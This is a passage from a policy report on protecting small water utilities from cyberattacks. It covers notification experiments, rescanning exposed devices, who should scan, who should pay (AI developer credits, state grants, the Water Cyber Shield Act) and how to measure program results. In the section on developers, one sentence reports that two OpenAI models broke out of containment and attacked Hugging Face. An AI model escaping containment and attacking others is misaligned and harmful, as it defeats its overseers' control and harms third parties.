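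None of these efforts had a comparison group, so some of the repairs might have happened anyway. Two academic experiments did have one. Durumeric and colleagues, in *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014), studied a serious flaw in software that encrypts web traffic. About three weeks after the flaw became public, they emailed half of the contacts for networks that still had vulnerable machines, and emailed the other half later. Li and colleagues, in *You've Got Vulnerability* (2016), warned thousands of contacts about several kinds of problem, including exposed industrial control systems, and varied whom they wrote to and how much detail they gave.

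| Effort | How owners heard | What happened | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys and the EPA, from October 2024 | EPA regional offices and the manufacturer | 24% secured in nine days, 58% in about a month; fewer than 20 of about 300 still open in May 2025 | No |
| Colorado, 2025 | State drinking water staff | 4 of 4 secured | No |
| CISA ransomware warnings, 2023 | Phone call or email from regional staff | 852 devices secured after 1,754 notices (49%) | No |
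| Heartbleed experiment, 2014 | One email to the network's contact | 39.5% patched after eight days, against 26.8% of those not yet told | Yes |
| Li and colleagues, 2016 | Emails to network contacts or national response teams | Detailed emails straight to the network's contact worked best; most recipients did nothing | Yes |

In the Heartbleed experiment, about two-thirds of the repairs in the group that got the email would probably have happened without it, which is a reason to discount CISA's 49 percent. But Heartbleed was in the news for weeks, and many administrators were already patching. Nobody knew the town's modem was a problem, so a repair there would more likely be due to the notice.

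CISA also said in 2024 that organizations enrolled in its scanning could cut their exposure by 40 percent in the first year, according to ExecutiveGov (2024). Organizations that volunteer for scanning are probably more eager to fix problems than others. The 40 percent figure also can't apply to a utility with a single open modem, which can only close the modem or leave it open.

Li and colleagues found that emailing the network's contact directly worked better than going through a national response team, which seems to contradict what happened with Censys and the EPA. The results probably differ because the EPA assigned people to work through the list for months, while a response team that gets a researcher's email may simply forward it. The network contact is also the wrong person for small utilities, because an email about the town's modem would go to the cellular carrier. Reminders didn't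 improve the results in Li's experiment, so a program whose first email gets no answer should call instead of sending a second.

A model can find the town's phone number and write the notice in plain words, in the same one-page form as a finished finding, but it shouldn't send the notice or make the call itself. An operator who gets an automated voice saying that the pumps are open to hackers will reasonably hang up. The caller also has to listen for things that weren't in the scan, such as the contractor having gone out of business.

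### Scanning again

Censys found that rescanning an address may not show whether a repair worked. All but two of the roughly 400 systems it studied had no web name, only a numeric address, and many internet providers change those addresses from time to time. If a town's modem loses power and comes back at a new address, a scan of the old one finds nothing and reports a success, even if the system is still exposed. The old address may by then belong to another customer, who could get a confusing phone call about a system they don't own.

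Censys therefore searched for the certificate that had first led it to the screens, and when an address disappeared, it looked for the same page title elsewhere. It scanned monthly at first and then every two months. A bare controller has no page title, but it may return a serial number when queried, which the contractor can also read off the label. A model could match last month's devices to this month's and flag the ones that seem to have moved.

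No model should close a case by itself. A system may stop responding to scans because someone fixed the exposure, the power went out or its address changed, and only someone on site knows which. The caller should ask what the contractor did, and the scanner should check again a few days later at a different time of day.

Repeat scans also catch mistakes that return. If lightning destroys the modem, the contractor may install a new one with the old settings. A technician who visited last year wouldn't know, but a monthly scan would detect it if someone has kept the contractor's list of lines current.

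### What nobody can see from outside

A scan shows only which devices respond to connections from the public internet. Some contractors use remote-control software that makes an outgoing connection to the software vendor's servers, so no port is open, yet anyone with the contractor's password can get in. The modem may be on a private network that the carrier runs for the contractor's customers, in which case an attacker who breaks into one pumphouse could reach the others without crossing the public internet. A scan also would not detect that someone had altered the pump program last year.

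The town could therefore get a clean result and still be easy to attack. A model asked for a friendly summary may write "your system is secure." The report should use wording closer to "On May 4 we checked these two addresses and got no reply from any control equipment. We did not look at anything else." It should then include two or three questions that a scan can't answer, starting with who can log in from home and how.

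gHale includes CISA's caution that an open port doesn't necessarily indicate a vulnerability. The protected gateway that CISA recommends, for example, has to respond to internet traffic so that users can log in. If a scanner flags that gateway as a problem every week, the operator will learn to ignore its reports.

### Who should run the scan

CISA is the obvious choice to do the scanning in the United States, because it has the scanning service, the regional staff and the power to identify owners, but it is short of people. It has lost about a third of its workforce since the start of 2025, and the administration's budget for next year would cut up to another quarter, though there is a plan to hire more than 300 people, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). Hinchman told Congress that the budget request for infrastructure assessments and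 related work was about 58 percent of this year's level, and that such cuts may limit help with vulnerability assessments at water systems.

A funding lapse can also stop the service. In February, CISA's acting director warned that "we will not be able to do proactive vulnerability scanning" if funding for its parent department lapsed, The Record reported. The department did shut down, and in late March Andersen testified for CISA at a House committee hearing on the harm from the shutdown (*Funding Lapse and Security Gaps*, 2026). CISA's guidance still directed operators to the scanning service in August, so the service has either resumed or never stopped.

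Besides its scan-based notices, CISA warns organizations when it gets a tip that a ransomware gang has already entered their network. One employee sent all of these warnings in 2024, more than 2,100 of them. He resigned in December 2025 after the department ordered him to move to another agency. People familiar with the program told Cybersecurity Dive that it had relied on his personal relationships with the researchers who supplied the tips. CISA said the program was continuing.

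An AI developer could run the scans itself. It has the money and the engineers, and a lapse in federal funding wouldn't stop it. But it can't compel a carrier to identify a customer, and a town it called wouldn't know the company. It would also be compiling a list of pumphouses with exposed systems while selling security products to some of their owners. Its model would be examining thousands of devices whose owners had never heard of the company, which would be hard to explain if a scan froze a controller.

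Censys's experience also counts against a purely public service. The EPA and CISA often find exposed control screens by scanning (*Internet-Exposed HMIs Pose Cybersecurity Risks to Water and Wastewater Systems*, 2024), but a private company's search found these 400. The company had the data and the agency could get utilities and the manufacturer to respond, but neither had managed the whole job alone. Texas has divided the work similarly in Project Watershed 250. The White House had been preparing that pilot, and similar ones for other sectors, for months before the July attacks, according to Sabin's *Trump administration tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems* (2026).

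Private offers without a public partner tend to be narrow. In August the security company Invicti offered qualifying water utilities three months of free web application scanning, according to Water Online's *Following FBI And EPA Warnings, Invicti Offers Complimentary AppSec Support*. The town has no web application to scan, and a utility that signed up the week of the offer would have had free scanning only until November.

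It is better for the developer to give its model to a public body, or to a nonprofit working for one, and let that organization do the scanning and calling. Reading control screens and matching tank names doesn't take the most capable model, so CISA could use a publicly available one even though it lacks early access to Mythos. The agency can replace each device's address with a code number before giving the record to the model, so that the developer never holds a usable list of targets. A state should be able to take over the list and the calls if federal funding lapses again, so it needs its own copy of the procedure and at least one person who has used it.

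In the invented example, the agency would have about 181 notices to deliver after checking. At three 20-minute calls per notice, delivery would take about 181 hours, a little over a month's work for one person and more than twice the time the analyst spent.

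## Who should pay

Utilities with exposed systems need someone to phone them and a contractor to secure their modems, and both have to be paid. AI developers have pledged more than a billion dollars to help defenders, but most of it is credits and subsidized use of their own models, which cover neither expense.

### What help costs

Here is a possible budget, with invented prices, for closing the imaginary town's modem and putting the contractor's remote access behind a protected gateway.

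| Cost | What it buys | First year | Each later year | Do credits cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model use | Reading the modem's settings and the pump program, drafting instructions | $100 | $40 | Yes |
| Checking findings | An analyst at $60 an hour | $150 | $60 | No |
| Field visits | A technician and the contractor for a day; later, half a day of the contractor's time | $3,000 | $600 | No |
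| Replacement equipment | A protected gateway | $1,750 | $0 | No |
| Upkeep | Updates and service for the gateway | $0 | $300 | No |
| Total | | $5,000 | $1,000 | |

The developer's credits would cover 2 percent of the first year's cost. If its own staff also checked the findings, its share would rise to 5 percent. If the town's controller is too old to secure, a new one might add $7,000, including programming and installation, for a total of $12,000.

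Credits are worth far more to an organization that owns a lot of software. A state agency with millions of lines of old code could easily spend more on model use than on travel, and its own programmers can fix the code.

The budget leaves out monitoring. Having a security company watch the town's systems around the clock might cost $500 a month, or $6,000 a year, more than the repair itself.

### What the developers have promised

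The largest commitment came from OpenAI, which on September 3 pledged $1 billion in subsidized access to its Daybreak models, along with training and technical support. OpenAI wants defenders to use the $1 billion within six months, by early March 2027. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* describes the money as "credit against OpenAI's own products." OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the size of the discount.

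The $1 billion pledge would come to $20,000 each if it were divided among 50,000 community water systems. But if every system used as much as the town, they would use about $100 each, or $5 million in total, which is 0.5% of the pledge. To meet the six-month target, defenders have to use about $5.5 million a day, and only organizations with a lot of code to scan can use that much.

A week later OpenAI announced an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for federal agencies, and extended the terms to state, local and tribal governments. According to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), the agreement runs from October 1, 2026 to the end of 2028. It waives the license fee, normally $15 per user per month, and halves the price of usage, including Daybreak Blue but not Daybreak Red.

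The offer saves the town $180 a year on one license, if it would have bought one, and $50 on usage. The town qualifies because it is a government. An electric cooperative or nonprofit hospital presumably wouldn't, and would have to apply for a share of the $1 billion.

Anthropic's program for state and local governments offers up to $15 million in credits, with a limit of $100,000 each for smaller governments, StateScoop reported. If every recipient got the maximum, the credits would cover 150 of the country's roughly 90,000 local governments. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing, according to Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to 15 countries*.

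In August Anthropic added a $35 million fund, also in credits, for organizations that secure open-source software. The town benefits only if a repaired component ends up in its equipment. Anthropic said it had also donated $4 million to open-source security groups through Glasswing. That brings the total to $150 million in credits and $4 million in cash.

A credit costs the developer less than its face value. If running a model costs 40 cents for each dollar charged, $1 billion in credits costs the developer at most $400 million, and less if some go unused. A program should therefore total credits and cash separately. If OpenAI gave a tenth of its pledge in cash, the $100 million would pay for about 33,000 field visits at $3,000 each, enough for one visit each to nearly three-quarters of the 45,000 small water systems.

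### Help that isn't tied to a model

The Community Cyber Resilience Foundation's $10 million comes to $20,000 for each of its 500 utilities. That would cover the town's repair with a new controller and eight years of upkeep, or a little over three years of monitoring. But the program has no time limit, and $20,000 spread over ten years is $2,000 a year. The founding companies supply their own products and staff, and if they count these at list price, the program costs them less than $10 million.

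Greig reported that the foundation may expand after the first 500 utilities if it succeeds. Another security company, Elastic, has offered technical support, and Dragos said other companies were interested.

*Civil-society initiative will pay cybersecurity vendors to protect rural water systems* (Geller, 2026) reports that the Water Watch Center was seeking philanthropic grants for its monitoring service when it launched in August. Jake Braun of DEF CON Franklin said the federal government ultimately needs to step in. The cost of expanding the service supports his view. At $6,000 a year per utility, monitoring the roughly 100 utilities that have contacted the center would cost $600,000 a year, and monitoring all 45,000 systems small enough to qualify would cost $270 million a year.

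Some states already give cash. Heyward (2026) reported in *New York awards $9M to protect water systems after cyberattacks* that the state awarded more than $9 million to 153 local water and wastewater projects in August, an average of about $59,000 each. Massachusetts offers grants of up to $50,000 from a $2 million fund, according to the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Amid Nationwide Cyberattacks, Treasurer Goldberg Highlights Grant Program*. Massachusetts applicants must be small systems or serve disadvantaged communities, and must already have a cybersecurity risk assessment. The imaginary town would be small enough but has never had an assessment, so somebody would have to pay for one before it could apply.

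Federal grants mostly go to larger utilities. In August, the EPA announced $11.75 million for ten midsize and large drinking water systems, or nearly $1.2 million each. Systems serving fewer than 10,000 people can't apply to this program, and its terms don't guarantee that recipients will spend the money on cybersecurity, as FDD (2025) pointed out when the EPA opened an earlier round. That money would pay for a $5,000 repair at 2,350 small utilities.

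### The Water Cyber Shield Act

Senators Adam Schiff and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill on August 7 that would provide much more. The U.S. Senate's *Water Cyber Shield Act of 2026* (2026) would authorize $300 million a year for drinking water and another $300 million a year for wastewater, from fiscal year 2027 through 2032. CyberScoop correctly reported the total as $600 million a year, but The Record's *Senate Democrats introduce bill to distribute $300 million annually* gives half that in its headline.

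Half of the bill's $600 million a year is for sewage treatment, which leaves $300 million for drinking water. That averages $6,000 for each of the 50,000 community water systems, enough for either a repair or a year of monitoring, but only half the $12,000 first-year cost of the town's repair with a new controller. The bill also covers schools, campgrounds and other places with their own wells, which bring the total to about 150,000 public water systems and lower the average to $2,000. The town would probably get more than the average, because states would have to give priority to systems with the greatest need for staff, expertise or money.

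Authorizing money only gives Congress permission to spend it, and a separate spending law has to provide it. Under the bill, any amount Congress doesn't provide in one year stays authorized for later years. According to Senator Schiff's office's *Summary of Water Cyber Shield Act of 2026* (2026), the money would go through the state revolving funds, from which states lend to utilities at low interest and relend the repayments. The bill's funding sections don't specify whether utilities would get grants or loans. A loan makes little sense for a $5,000 repair, because the paperwork could cost nearly as much.

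The bill would also require utilities to meet minimum cybersecurity standards, which the EPA would set and could vary by a system's size and risk. Each year the EPA, or a state that takes over enforcement, would inspect a sample of systems and could force them to correct violations. The security documents that utilities submit would be exempt from federal, state and local public-records laws, which would also solve a problem for intermediaries.

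The funding is partly a response to opponents of the EPA's 2023 attempt to regulate, who argued that utilities would have to charge customers more, The Record reported. Senator Schiff's office says the new bill is "not an unfunded mandate," but it would become one if Congress passed the standards and never provided the money.

The U.S. Senate sent the bill to its Committee on Environment and Public Works, and it seems to have gone no further. That bill and a smaller House bill will both lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. The House bill would let an existing grant program pay for protection against cyberattacks but keep the program's limit of $25 million a year, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 5868 Introduced* (2025). That limit works out to about $500 a year per community water system.

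### Three ways to decide who owes what

A spillover harm, or negative externality, is a cost that one party's activity imposes on others who have no say in it. If a company sells a tool that makes attacks cheaper and a town pays for the damage, the company has too little reason to be careful. Charging the company for some of the harm corrects this.

Ability to pay is a different standard. It asks how much a payment would hurt, whoever caused the problem.

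A third approach puts the cost on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed it in the 1970s to decide who should pay for accidents. The contractor could have prevented the town's problem with a few minutes' work on the day they installed the modem. Billing the contractor now for a dozen old modems might only persuade a small firm to drop its small customers. The approach is more useful for new work, where towns could refuse to pay for an installation until someone has checked it from outside.

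No single payer comes out first on all three.

### Developers and equipment makers

The main argument for charging AI developers is that AI makes attacks cheaper, which harms third parties. The danger can also come from the models themselves. Cybersecurity Dive describes an incident in which two of OpenAI's models broke out of containment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. Developers can also afford to help, and they gain users by doing so.

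However, the July attackers may not have used AI at all, and future attackers may use open-weight models from companies that have made no pledges. Charging only OpenAI and Anthropic would put the whole cost on two companies that vet people before giving them their strongest security tools. Developers are well placed to block misuse of their own models and find flaws in shared software, but they can't cheaply secure an operator's modem. This supports having them pay a substantial share of the cost, but not all of it.

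Equipment makers can prevent flaws in their own products most cheaply, since one patch or safer factory setting can protect every unit. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is due to make this a legal duty from December 2027. Manufacturers will have to supply security updates, usually for at least five years, which is short for a controller that may run for twenty.

Charging manufacturers for old equipment is harder, because some have gone out of business and the others set their prices before anyone expected these costs. A trade-in discount on a retired controller is more realistic, since the manufacturer gets a sale and the town gets a controller that still receives patches.

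### Customers and insurers

Americans paid an average of $531 for household water in 2025, according to CBS News' *Americans are paying 62% more for water than a decade ago*. Suppose the town's 900 people live in 360 households. The $1,000 of yearly upkeep would cost each household less than $3, and a $12,000 repair would cost each one $33, about 6 percent of the average yearly bill. The town could pay for the repair if it had to, but it might also need that money to fix a leaking main.

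In a system with only 50 households, the $12,000 repair would cost each household $240, nearly half an average year's bill. A CyberScoop article describes many small utilities as below the "cyber poverty line," meaning they lack the money, staff or expertise to protect themselves. Whether a utility can afford a cheap repair depends heavily on how many households share the cost.

A small water system's customers have good reason to pay something toward its cyber defense, since they drink the water, and a town council that pays for upkeep is more likely to notice when nobody does it. But if the town's wells also supply a hospital that serves the whole county, the town's households shouldn't pay to protect the rest of the county. In England and Wales, customers pay through regulated bills, which works because most water companies there have at least hundreds of thousands of customers.

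Insurers save money when attacks fail, so in principle they should be willing to pay for prevention. Many US towns insure one another through a shared pool. In a made-up example, if a $3,000 security visit cut a town's yearly chance of a $100,000 claim from 3 percent to 1 percent, the pool would save an average of $2,000 a year and recover the cost in 18 months. An insurer has no financial reason to pay if the utility has no cyber coverage or its policy excludes attacks by foreign governments, which is probably true of many small utilities. Insurance pools are worth asking for money, but a program can't count on them.

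### Governments and charity

States can pay for things that credits can't cover, and they can fund security upgrades as part of construction projects. When a town borrows from the state revolving fund for a new pump, it could include the gateway and a new controller in the same loan. The EPA's *Strengthening and Integrating Cybersecurity Measures into State Revolving Fund (SRF) Funded Projects* (2025) encourages states to help borrowers do this. But a town's protection would then depend on which state it is in, and poor states with many tiny systems would have less money to meet greater needs.

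The best argument for national funding is that the attackers may be working for another country's government, and a town of 900 isn't expected to pay for its own missile defense. A national budget can also move money from rich states to poor ones. The EPA already does some of this work. In 2025 it found vulnerabilities at 277 water systems, about one community system in 180, and worked with them on repairs. But federal help has been limited and unreliable. StateScoop noted that state and local governments were struggling to fill gaps left by canceled federal funding when Anthropic offered its credits.

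Charities can move quickly and afford to support a trial that fails. That makes them a good source of money for finding out what a visit costs or whether operators keep the gateway running, but a poor one for monitoring that has to continue for decades.

### Are credits just marketing?

It is fair to call credits marketing. When OpenAI's government agreement ends in December 2028, many agencies will have trained their staff on its tools and written their procedures around them, and they will face whatever OpenAI charges in 2029. The six-month target for the $1 billion also favors work that uses up credits quickly, such as scanning large amounts of code, over slow work that uses almost none, such as closing modems.

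The dependence objection is strongest for an agency that runs a model every day. It hardly applies to the town, because a closed modem stays closed after the credits expire.

Supporters reply that no other help is available as fast. Errol Weiss of the Health Information Sharing and Analysis Center told Cybersecurity Dive that subsidized access can help deliver security to the "last mile" in health care. OpenAI made an offer worth up to $1 million within weeks of the July attacks, while Congress has yet to pass anything. A developer can issue credits without a vote, and no other payer has offered anything near $1 billion.

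The speed argument is weaker than it sounds, though. Credits don't shorten the contractor's waiting list, and others also moved quickly. New York announced its grants on August 3, a week after the attacks began. The Water Watch Center launched on August 7 with money for security companies, nearly a month before OpenAI's $1 billion pledge. Both built on earlier work, since New York had announced its water security standards in March and the center grew out of a project that was almost two years old. That is a reason to fund such organizations before an emergency.

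The worst effect of credits may be that they discourage others from paying. A legislator who hears that a company has put $1 billion into protecting water systems could reasonably conclude that small utilities don't need public money. Programs should accept credits, but a state shouldn't count them toward its own share of the cost. The recipient should also get in writing the price it will pay once the credits run out, and keep its records in a form that another company's model can read.

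### What Anthropic hasn't said

Sabin noted that Anthropic left open who pays for partners' computing in its October program for critical infrastructure. By contrast, customers who scan their code with Mythos 5 through Claude Security pay for the scans as ordinary usage.

If partners pay, they will pass the cost on. For the town that means about $100, which shouldn't affect its decision. The cost matters more at a large plant, where a model may have to search the software of hundreds of devices. A small utility considering a partner's offer should first ask who pays for the engineers' time and travel, because those cost the most.

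### Splitting the bill

Suppose a state wants to help 1,000 utilities like the town, and 200 of them need new controllers. At the prices above, the first year costs $6.4 million. One workable split would be:

| Cost | Amount | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Model use | $100,000 | Developer, in credits |
| Checking findings | $150,000 | Developer, in cash |
| Field visits | $3 million | Developer and state, half each |
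| Gateways | $1.75 million | State |
| New controllers | $1.4 million | Manufacturers, through a 25 percent trade-in discount; state pays the rest |
| Upkeep from the second year | $1 million a year | Customers |

The developer pays $1.75 million, nearly all of it in cash, the state pays $4.3 million, and the manufacturers pay $350,000. Paying for the checking gives the developer a reason to send fewer false alarms. The decision to assign half the cost of the visits is a judgment about spillover, and a quarter or three-quarters could also be reasonable. Customers pay for upkeep because it costs the average household less than $3 a year, but the state should cover it for systems with fewer than about 100 households.

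If developers offer only credits, the state's share rises to $5.95 million, still well below the $9 million New York gave to 153 projects. A state without that much could use charitable money to help its first 100 utilities and ask the legislature for the rest once it knows the actual prices.

The same repairs at all 45,000 small systems would cost about $288 million, slightly less than one year of the drinking water money in the Water Cyber Shield Act. The developers would contribute about $74 million in cash, less than a tenth of what OpenAI has pledged in subsidized access. OpenAI could raise much of that by converting credits that nobody uses by March into cash. It has no reason to pay full value for them, since unused credits cost it nothing. But even at five cents on the dollar, $400 million in leftover credits would become $20 million, enough for more than 6,600 visits.

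An electric cooperative with 10,000 customers needs less financial help than the smallest water systems. A $12,000 repair costs each customer $1.20, so the cooperative can pay for its own equipment and visits and use a developer's credits for the analysis. A program with limited cash should reserve it for those water systems.

The funder should pay the contractor directly, so that a town with no spare cash doesn't have to wait for reimbursement. The program can hold back part of the contractor's fee until someone has checked from outside that the modem no longer responds.

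## Testing whether a program works

Once a program has paid for calls, visits and gateways, its funder needs to know how many operators are safer as a result. Most programs publish figures that can't show this.

### Why the usual numbers mislead

Developers can count credits automatically, but the count only measures how much people used the product. A state agency could spend $100,000 in credits scanning old code without fixing any of it.

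Enrollment can also mislead, because an operator can sign up and then do nothing more. Microsoft offers rural hospitals free security assessments. *Enhancing cybersecurity for rural health resilience* (Behncken and Burchfield) counted more than 550 participating hospitals, and *700 rural hospitals and counting* (National Rural Health Association, 2025) reported 700 by December 2025. But when about a third of the country's rural hospitals had joined, TechTarget reported results from only 250 completed assessments, and an assessment lists a hospital's problems without fixing them. The Water Watch Center total that Teale reported also counts contacts.

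The number of flaws found goes up when the model improves, but also when analysts check its output less carefully. A program that sends the town forty trivial findings would also score higher on that measure than one that secures the modem.

Some funders have tried to look further. The Department of Energy's *Rural Coop Cyber Capabilities Program* (2021) describes a $7.7 million project for electric cooperatives that planned to judge its success by how far utilities used its offerings to strengthen their defenses. That is a better aim, but the people running such a program can easily track use of the offerings without checking whether defenses improved.

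### Six measures to use instead

| Measure | How to count it | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Share of eligible operators reached | Operators who talked with the program, out of all who qualify | Dividing by the number who applied |
| Weaknesses confirmed as fixed | Repairs that someone other than the repairer checked, out of all confirmed weaknesses | Taking the contractor's word |
| Days from finding to fix | Days until operators have fixed half of all confirmed weaknesses | Averaging only the finished repairs |
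| Weaknesses that return | Repaired weaknesses that are open again after 6 or 12 months | Ending the scans when the pilot ends |
| Plant disruptions caused | Unplanned pump stops, overflows or pressure losses within a week of a change, per 100 changes | Leaving out those that customers didn't notice |
| Hours asked of the operator | Time spent on forms, calls, visits and follow-up | Counting only scheduled training |

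The third measure, time to fix, needs the most care. Suppose a program confirms 100 weaknesses, and operators fix 40 of them in an average of ten days and leave the rest open. The ten-day average excludes the 60 open weaknesses, so the program should report that more than half were still open after, say, 90 days.

It is easy to undercount the hours a program takes from the people it is meant to help. In England, MHCLG Digital's *Insights from the local government CAF pilot* (2022) reported more than 50 hours of workshops with ten councils, which leaves out any time the councils spent preparing. The town's operator has perhaps 20 hours a week for the whole water system, so a program that needs 15 hours of their time would use most of a week's work.

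The program should report all six measures together, because improving one can worsen another. For example, a contractor who rushes to reduce the time to a fix may cause more overflows.

### The Cyber Readiness Institute's pilot

The most informative published trial with small water utilities tested a free security course with a personal coach and didn't use a frontier model. The Cyber Readiness Institute, a nonprofit, began offering the course to utilities in 2023. Microsoft sponsored the pilot, and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies was a partner. They hoped to engage up to 200 small and medium-sized utilities over two years.

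One employee at each utility took the course, which covers passwords and two-step logins, software updates, phishing (messages that trick people into giving attackers access) and safe file storage. That employee then wrote a plan for responding to an attack and trained everyone else. The coach met with them regularly to answer questions and help adapt the materials. The Cyber Readiness Institute's *Resiliency for Water Utilities Pilot Interim Report* estimated that the course would take an hour a week for six weeks.

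Recruiting was hard. The institute's staff spoke at conferences and called more than 1,100 utilities. The calls produced 161 interest forms, but only a handful of utilities started as a result. (The same final report counts 113 interest forms for the whole pilot and doesn't explain the difference.) Recruiting through water associations worked much better, with more than half of those utilities finishing, compared with a third of the others.

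| | By September 2024 | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed interest | 89 | 113 |
| Began the course | 59 | 72 |
| Finished | 35 | 43 |

The second phase was supposed to support 150 more utilities. The totals suggest that 13 more started and 8 more finished, though the institute may have tightened its definition of finishing. Small, medium and large utilities took part in roughly equal numbers, so only about a third of the participants were in the town's size group. Completion rates were similar in all three groups.

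The Cyber Readiness Institute reports that 76.7 percent of coached utilities finished, against 23.3 percent of those that worked alone. These figures are almost certainly shares of the 43 utilities that finished, since they add up to 100 percent and match 33 and 10 out of 43. They can't be completion rates, because 76.7 percent of the 60 coached utilities is 46, more than finished in total. If they are shares of the finishers, 55 percent of coached utilities finished (33 of 60), compared with 83 percent of those that declined a coach (10 of 12).

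That wouldn't mean coaching does harm, since the utilities that turned down a coach were probably the most confident. But it removes the pilot's main statistical evidence that coaching helps, a finding that Microsoft's *New findings show how hands-on support can improve water sector cybersecurity* (2026) repeats. The other evidence is suggestive. In an earlier pilot with coaches, 72 percent of participants finished, compared with 11 and 41 percent in two pilots without coaches, though the pilots had different participants. One water employee said she finished only because she felt accountable to her coach. The institute could have settled the question by assigning coaches at random.

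Lack of time seems to have been the main reason people quit. One employee described a team "swamped with day-to-day operations," and most participants needed much longer than six weeks. In a survey about what might stop them from acting on the training, participants most often named a lack of security staff (26 responses), money (24) and guidance (13). Several people also stopped at exactly 84 percent, where a lesson titled "Congratulations" made the course look finished. The institute could find this flaw only because it had recorded where each person stopped, and it moved the lesson to the end.

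The institute concluded that free materials aren't enough, that governments should pay for hands-on help, and that programs should recruit through water associations. It also wants states to count security training toward operators' licenses. New York already gives wastewater operators four hours of credit for the course, which it began doing after one operator submitted a certificate. Microsoft says the program is now permanent.

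These conclusions are plausible, but the pilot measured course completion and what participants said they intended to do, and neither report includes a count of repairs. Some participants asked for more on operational technology. The course hardly covers it, so the town's operator could earn the certificate without closing off the modem.

### Cooperatives and English councils

Electric cooperatives have a similar program. The National Rural Electric Cooperative Association (NRECA) began asking its members to meet ten basic security goals in January 2023. About 20 months later, NRECA reported that 415 cooperatives had joined and 112 of them (27 percent) had met all ten. According to NRECA's *Co-op Cyber Goals Program* (2025), cooperatives work at their own pace and update their own status, so this figure is also self-reported. Since January 2026, one insurer has offered 5 percent off cyber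 insurance to cooperatives that meet all 20 current goals, which gives that insurer a reason to check.

After ransomware attacks on several English councils, the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government gave 192 councils £19.9 million between 2021 and 2023. Each council got a plan that listed its weaknesses in order of seriousness. The ministry's *Local Digital programme monitoring and evaluation final report* gives each unfinished task 10, 5 or 1 points, and by January 2025 the councils had cut their combined total by 83 percent. Many took far longer than the 12 months the ministry had allowed.

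The 83 percent comes from the councils' own reports and includes work that would have happened anyway, such as health checks that a government network already required. Interviews suggested that many councils tested their backups once, when they installed them, and not regularly afterwards. The evaluators put the benefits at £63.7 million over ten years against costs of £28.9 million, using a model whose cost estimates came from two past attacks. MHCLG's *Local Digital programme evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that nobody could estimate the program's effect statistically because there was no baseline or comparison group.

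The ministry came close to having both a baseline and a comparison group. More than 90 percent of councils had answered a survey about their ransomware defenses before the help began, and in an earlier paper the evaluators still hoped to use it for a before-and-after comparison, according to MHCLG. The ministry also left out 146 of the councils it had scored, many with the same scores as councils it chose. Among councils scoring 10 to 20 points, 28 got help and 86 did not. But the survey's risk factors and weights changed during the selection. If the ministry had kept the survey fixed and sent it to all the councils again two years later, it would have had a rough comparison at little cost.

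### Where operators drop out

A program should record how many operators it loses at each stage. In an invented example, a state has 1,000 eligible utilities. Of these, 300 answer, 150 enroll, 120 receive findings and 60 confirm a fix, so the program protects 6 percent of them.

| Stage | Result | Rate | Protected if the rate doubles | Protected if half the losses disappear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
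| Answer | 300 of 1,000 | 30% | 12% | 13% |
| Enroll | 150 of 300 | 50% | 12% | 9% |
| Receive findings | 120 of 150 | 80% | 7.5% (the rate can only reach 100%) | 6.8% |
| Confirm a fix | 60 of 120 | 50% | 12% | 9% |

The rates at each stage multiply, so doubling any one of them doubles the number of repairs, if that rate is 50% or lower. The program should work on the repair rate first, because doubling it means helping only the 60 utilities that have their findings and haven't acted on them. Doubling the number of utilities that answer would also add 60 repairs, but the program would have to enroll another 150 utilities and produce findings for another 120.

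Repairs alone can't protect more than 12 percent of utilities, because only 120 have findings. To protect more, the program has to reach more operators, and those who answer only the third call will probably be less willing to enroll. Halving the losses at all four stages would protect 33 percent.

Some of the 30 utilities that enrolled but received no findings may have had nothing wrong. The program should count those utilities separately instead of treating them as losses.

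| Delivery route | Stages it improves | Where it still loses small operators |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access | Findings, if the operator has security staff | Every stage after enrollment |
| Coordinators and state agencies | Answering and enrolling, because operators may know the caller | Fixes, unless someone visits |
| Service companies and volunteers | Findings and fixes | Answering, and agreeing to a service |
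| Finished findings | Findings, with no need to enroll | Owners missing from the list; fixes |
| Hosted scans | Findings, even before anyone answers; confirming fixes | Identifying owners; fixes |

The table shows why one route is rarely enough. A state could scan operators' systems from outside, have a rural water association phone the operators, and send a technician to those who don't act. An open invitation would probably do badly at the first stage. When the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research organization, helped offer a free website scan through a newsletter with more than 85,000 recipients, fewer than 1 percent signed up.

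### A fair comparison

The Heartbleed experiment showed that owners make many repairs without being notified, so comparing the number of open modems before and after the visits would overstate the program's effect.

A stepped-wedge trial, which medical researchers often use, avoids this. Every group starts without the help, then groups begin receiving it one after another, in random order, until all have it. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* argues that researchers who already believe the help works can't justify delaying it just to measure it, but that the design is reasonable when a phased start is unavoidable. A program with four technicians can't visit 400 utilities at once, so drawing lots for the order is also fair.

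For a test of visits, the program would proceed as follows:

1. Scan every eligible utility from outside and list those with an exposed control device.
2. Send all of them the free warning on the first day. Nobody should leave an owner uninformed for the sake of a trial.
3. Put all the customers of one contractor in the same group, because a contractor who fixes one pumphouse may fix the others.
4. Balance the groups by state and size, then draw lots for the order in which visits begin.
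5. Scan all the groups every month, and compare those that have had visits with those still waiting in the same month.

Step 3 is based on a warning in *Best Practices for Notification Studies for Security and Privacy Issues on the Internet* (Maass, Pridöhl and colleagues, 2021) that recipients who share a service provider can learn about one another's treatment. The paper also recommends rescanning just before contacting anyone, to avoid notifying people about problems they have already fixed.

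The comparison has to include every utility in each group, even those that refuse a visit. Otherwise the program would be comparing willing operators in one group with all operators in the other. Utilities should also learn the date of their visit only about a month ahead. An operator who knows in January that a free technician is coming in October may put off repairs until then, which would make the visits look more effective than they are.

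### How many utilities, and for how long

The test needs enough utilities to separate a real difference from luck. An approximate formula for the number in each group is:

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (q − p)²

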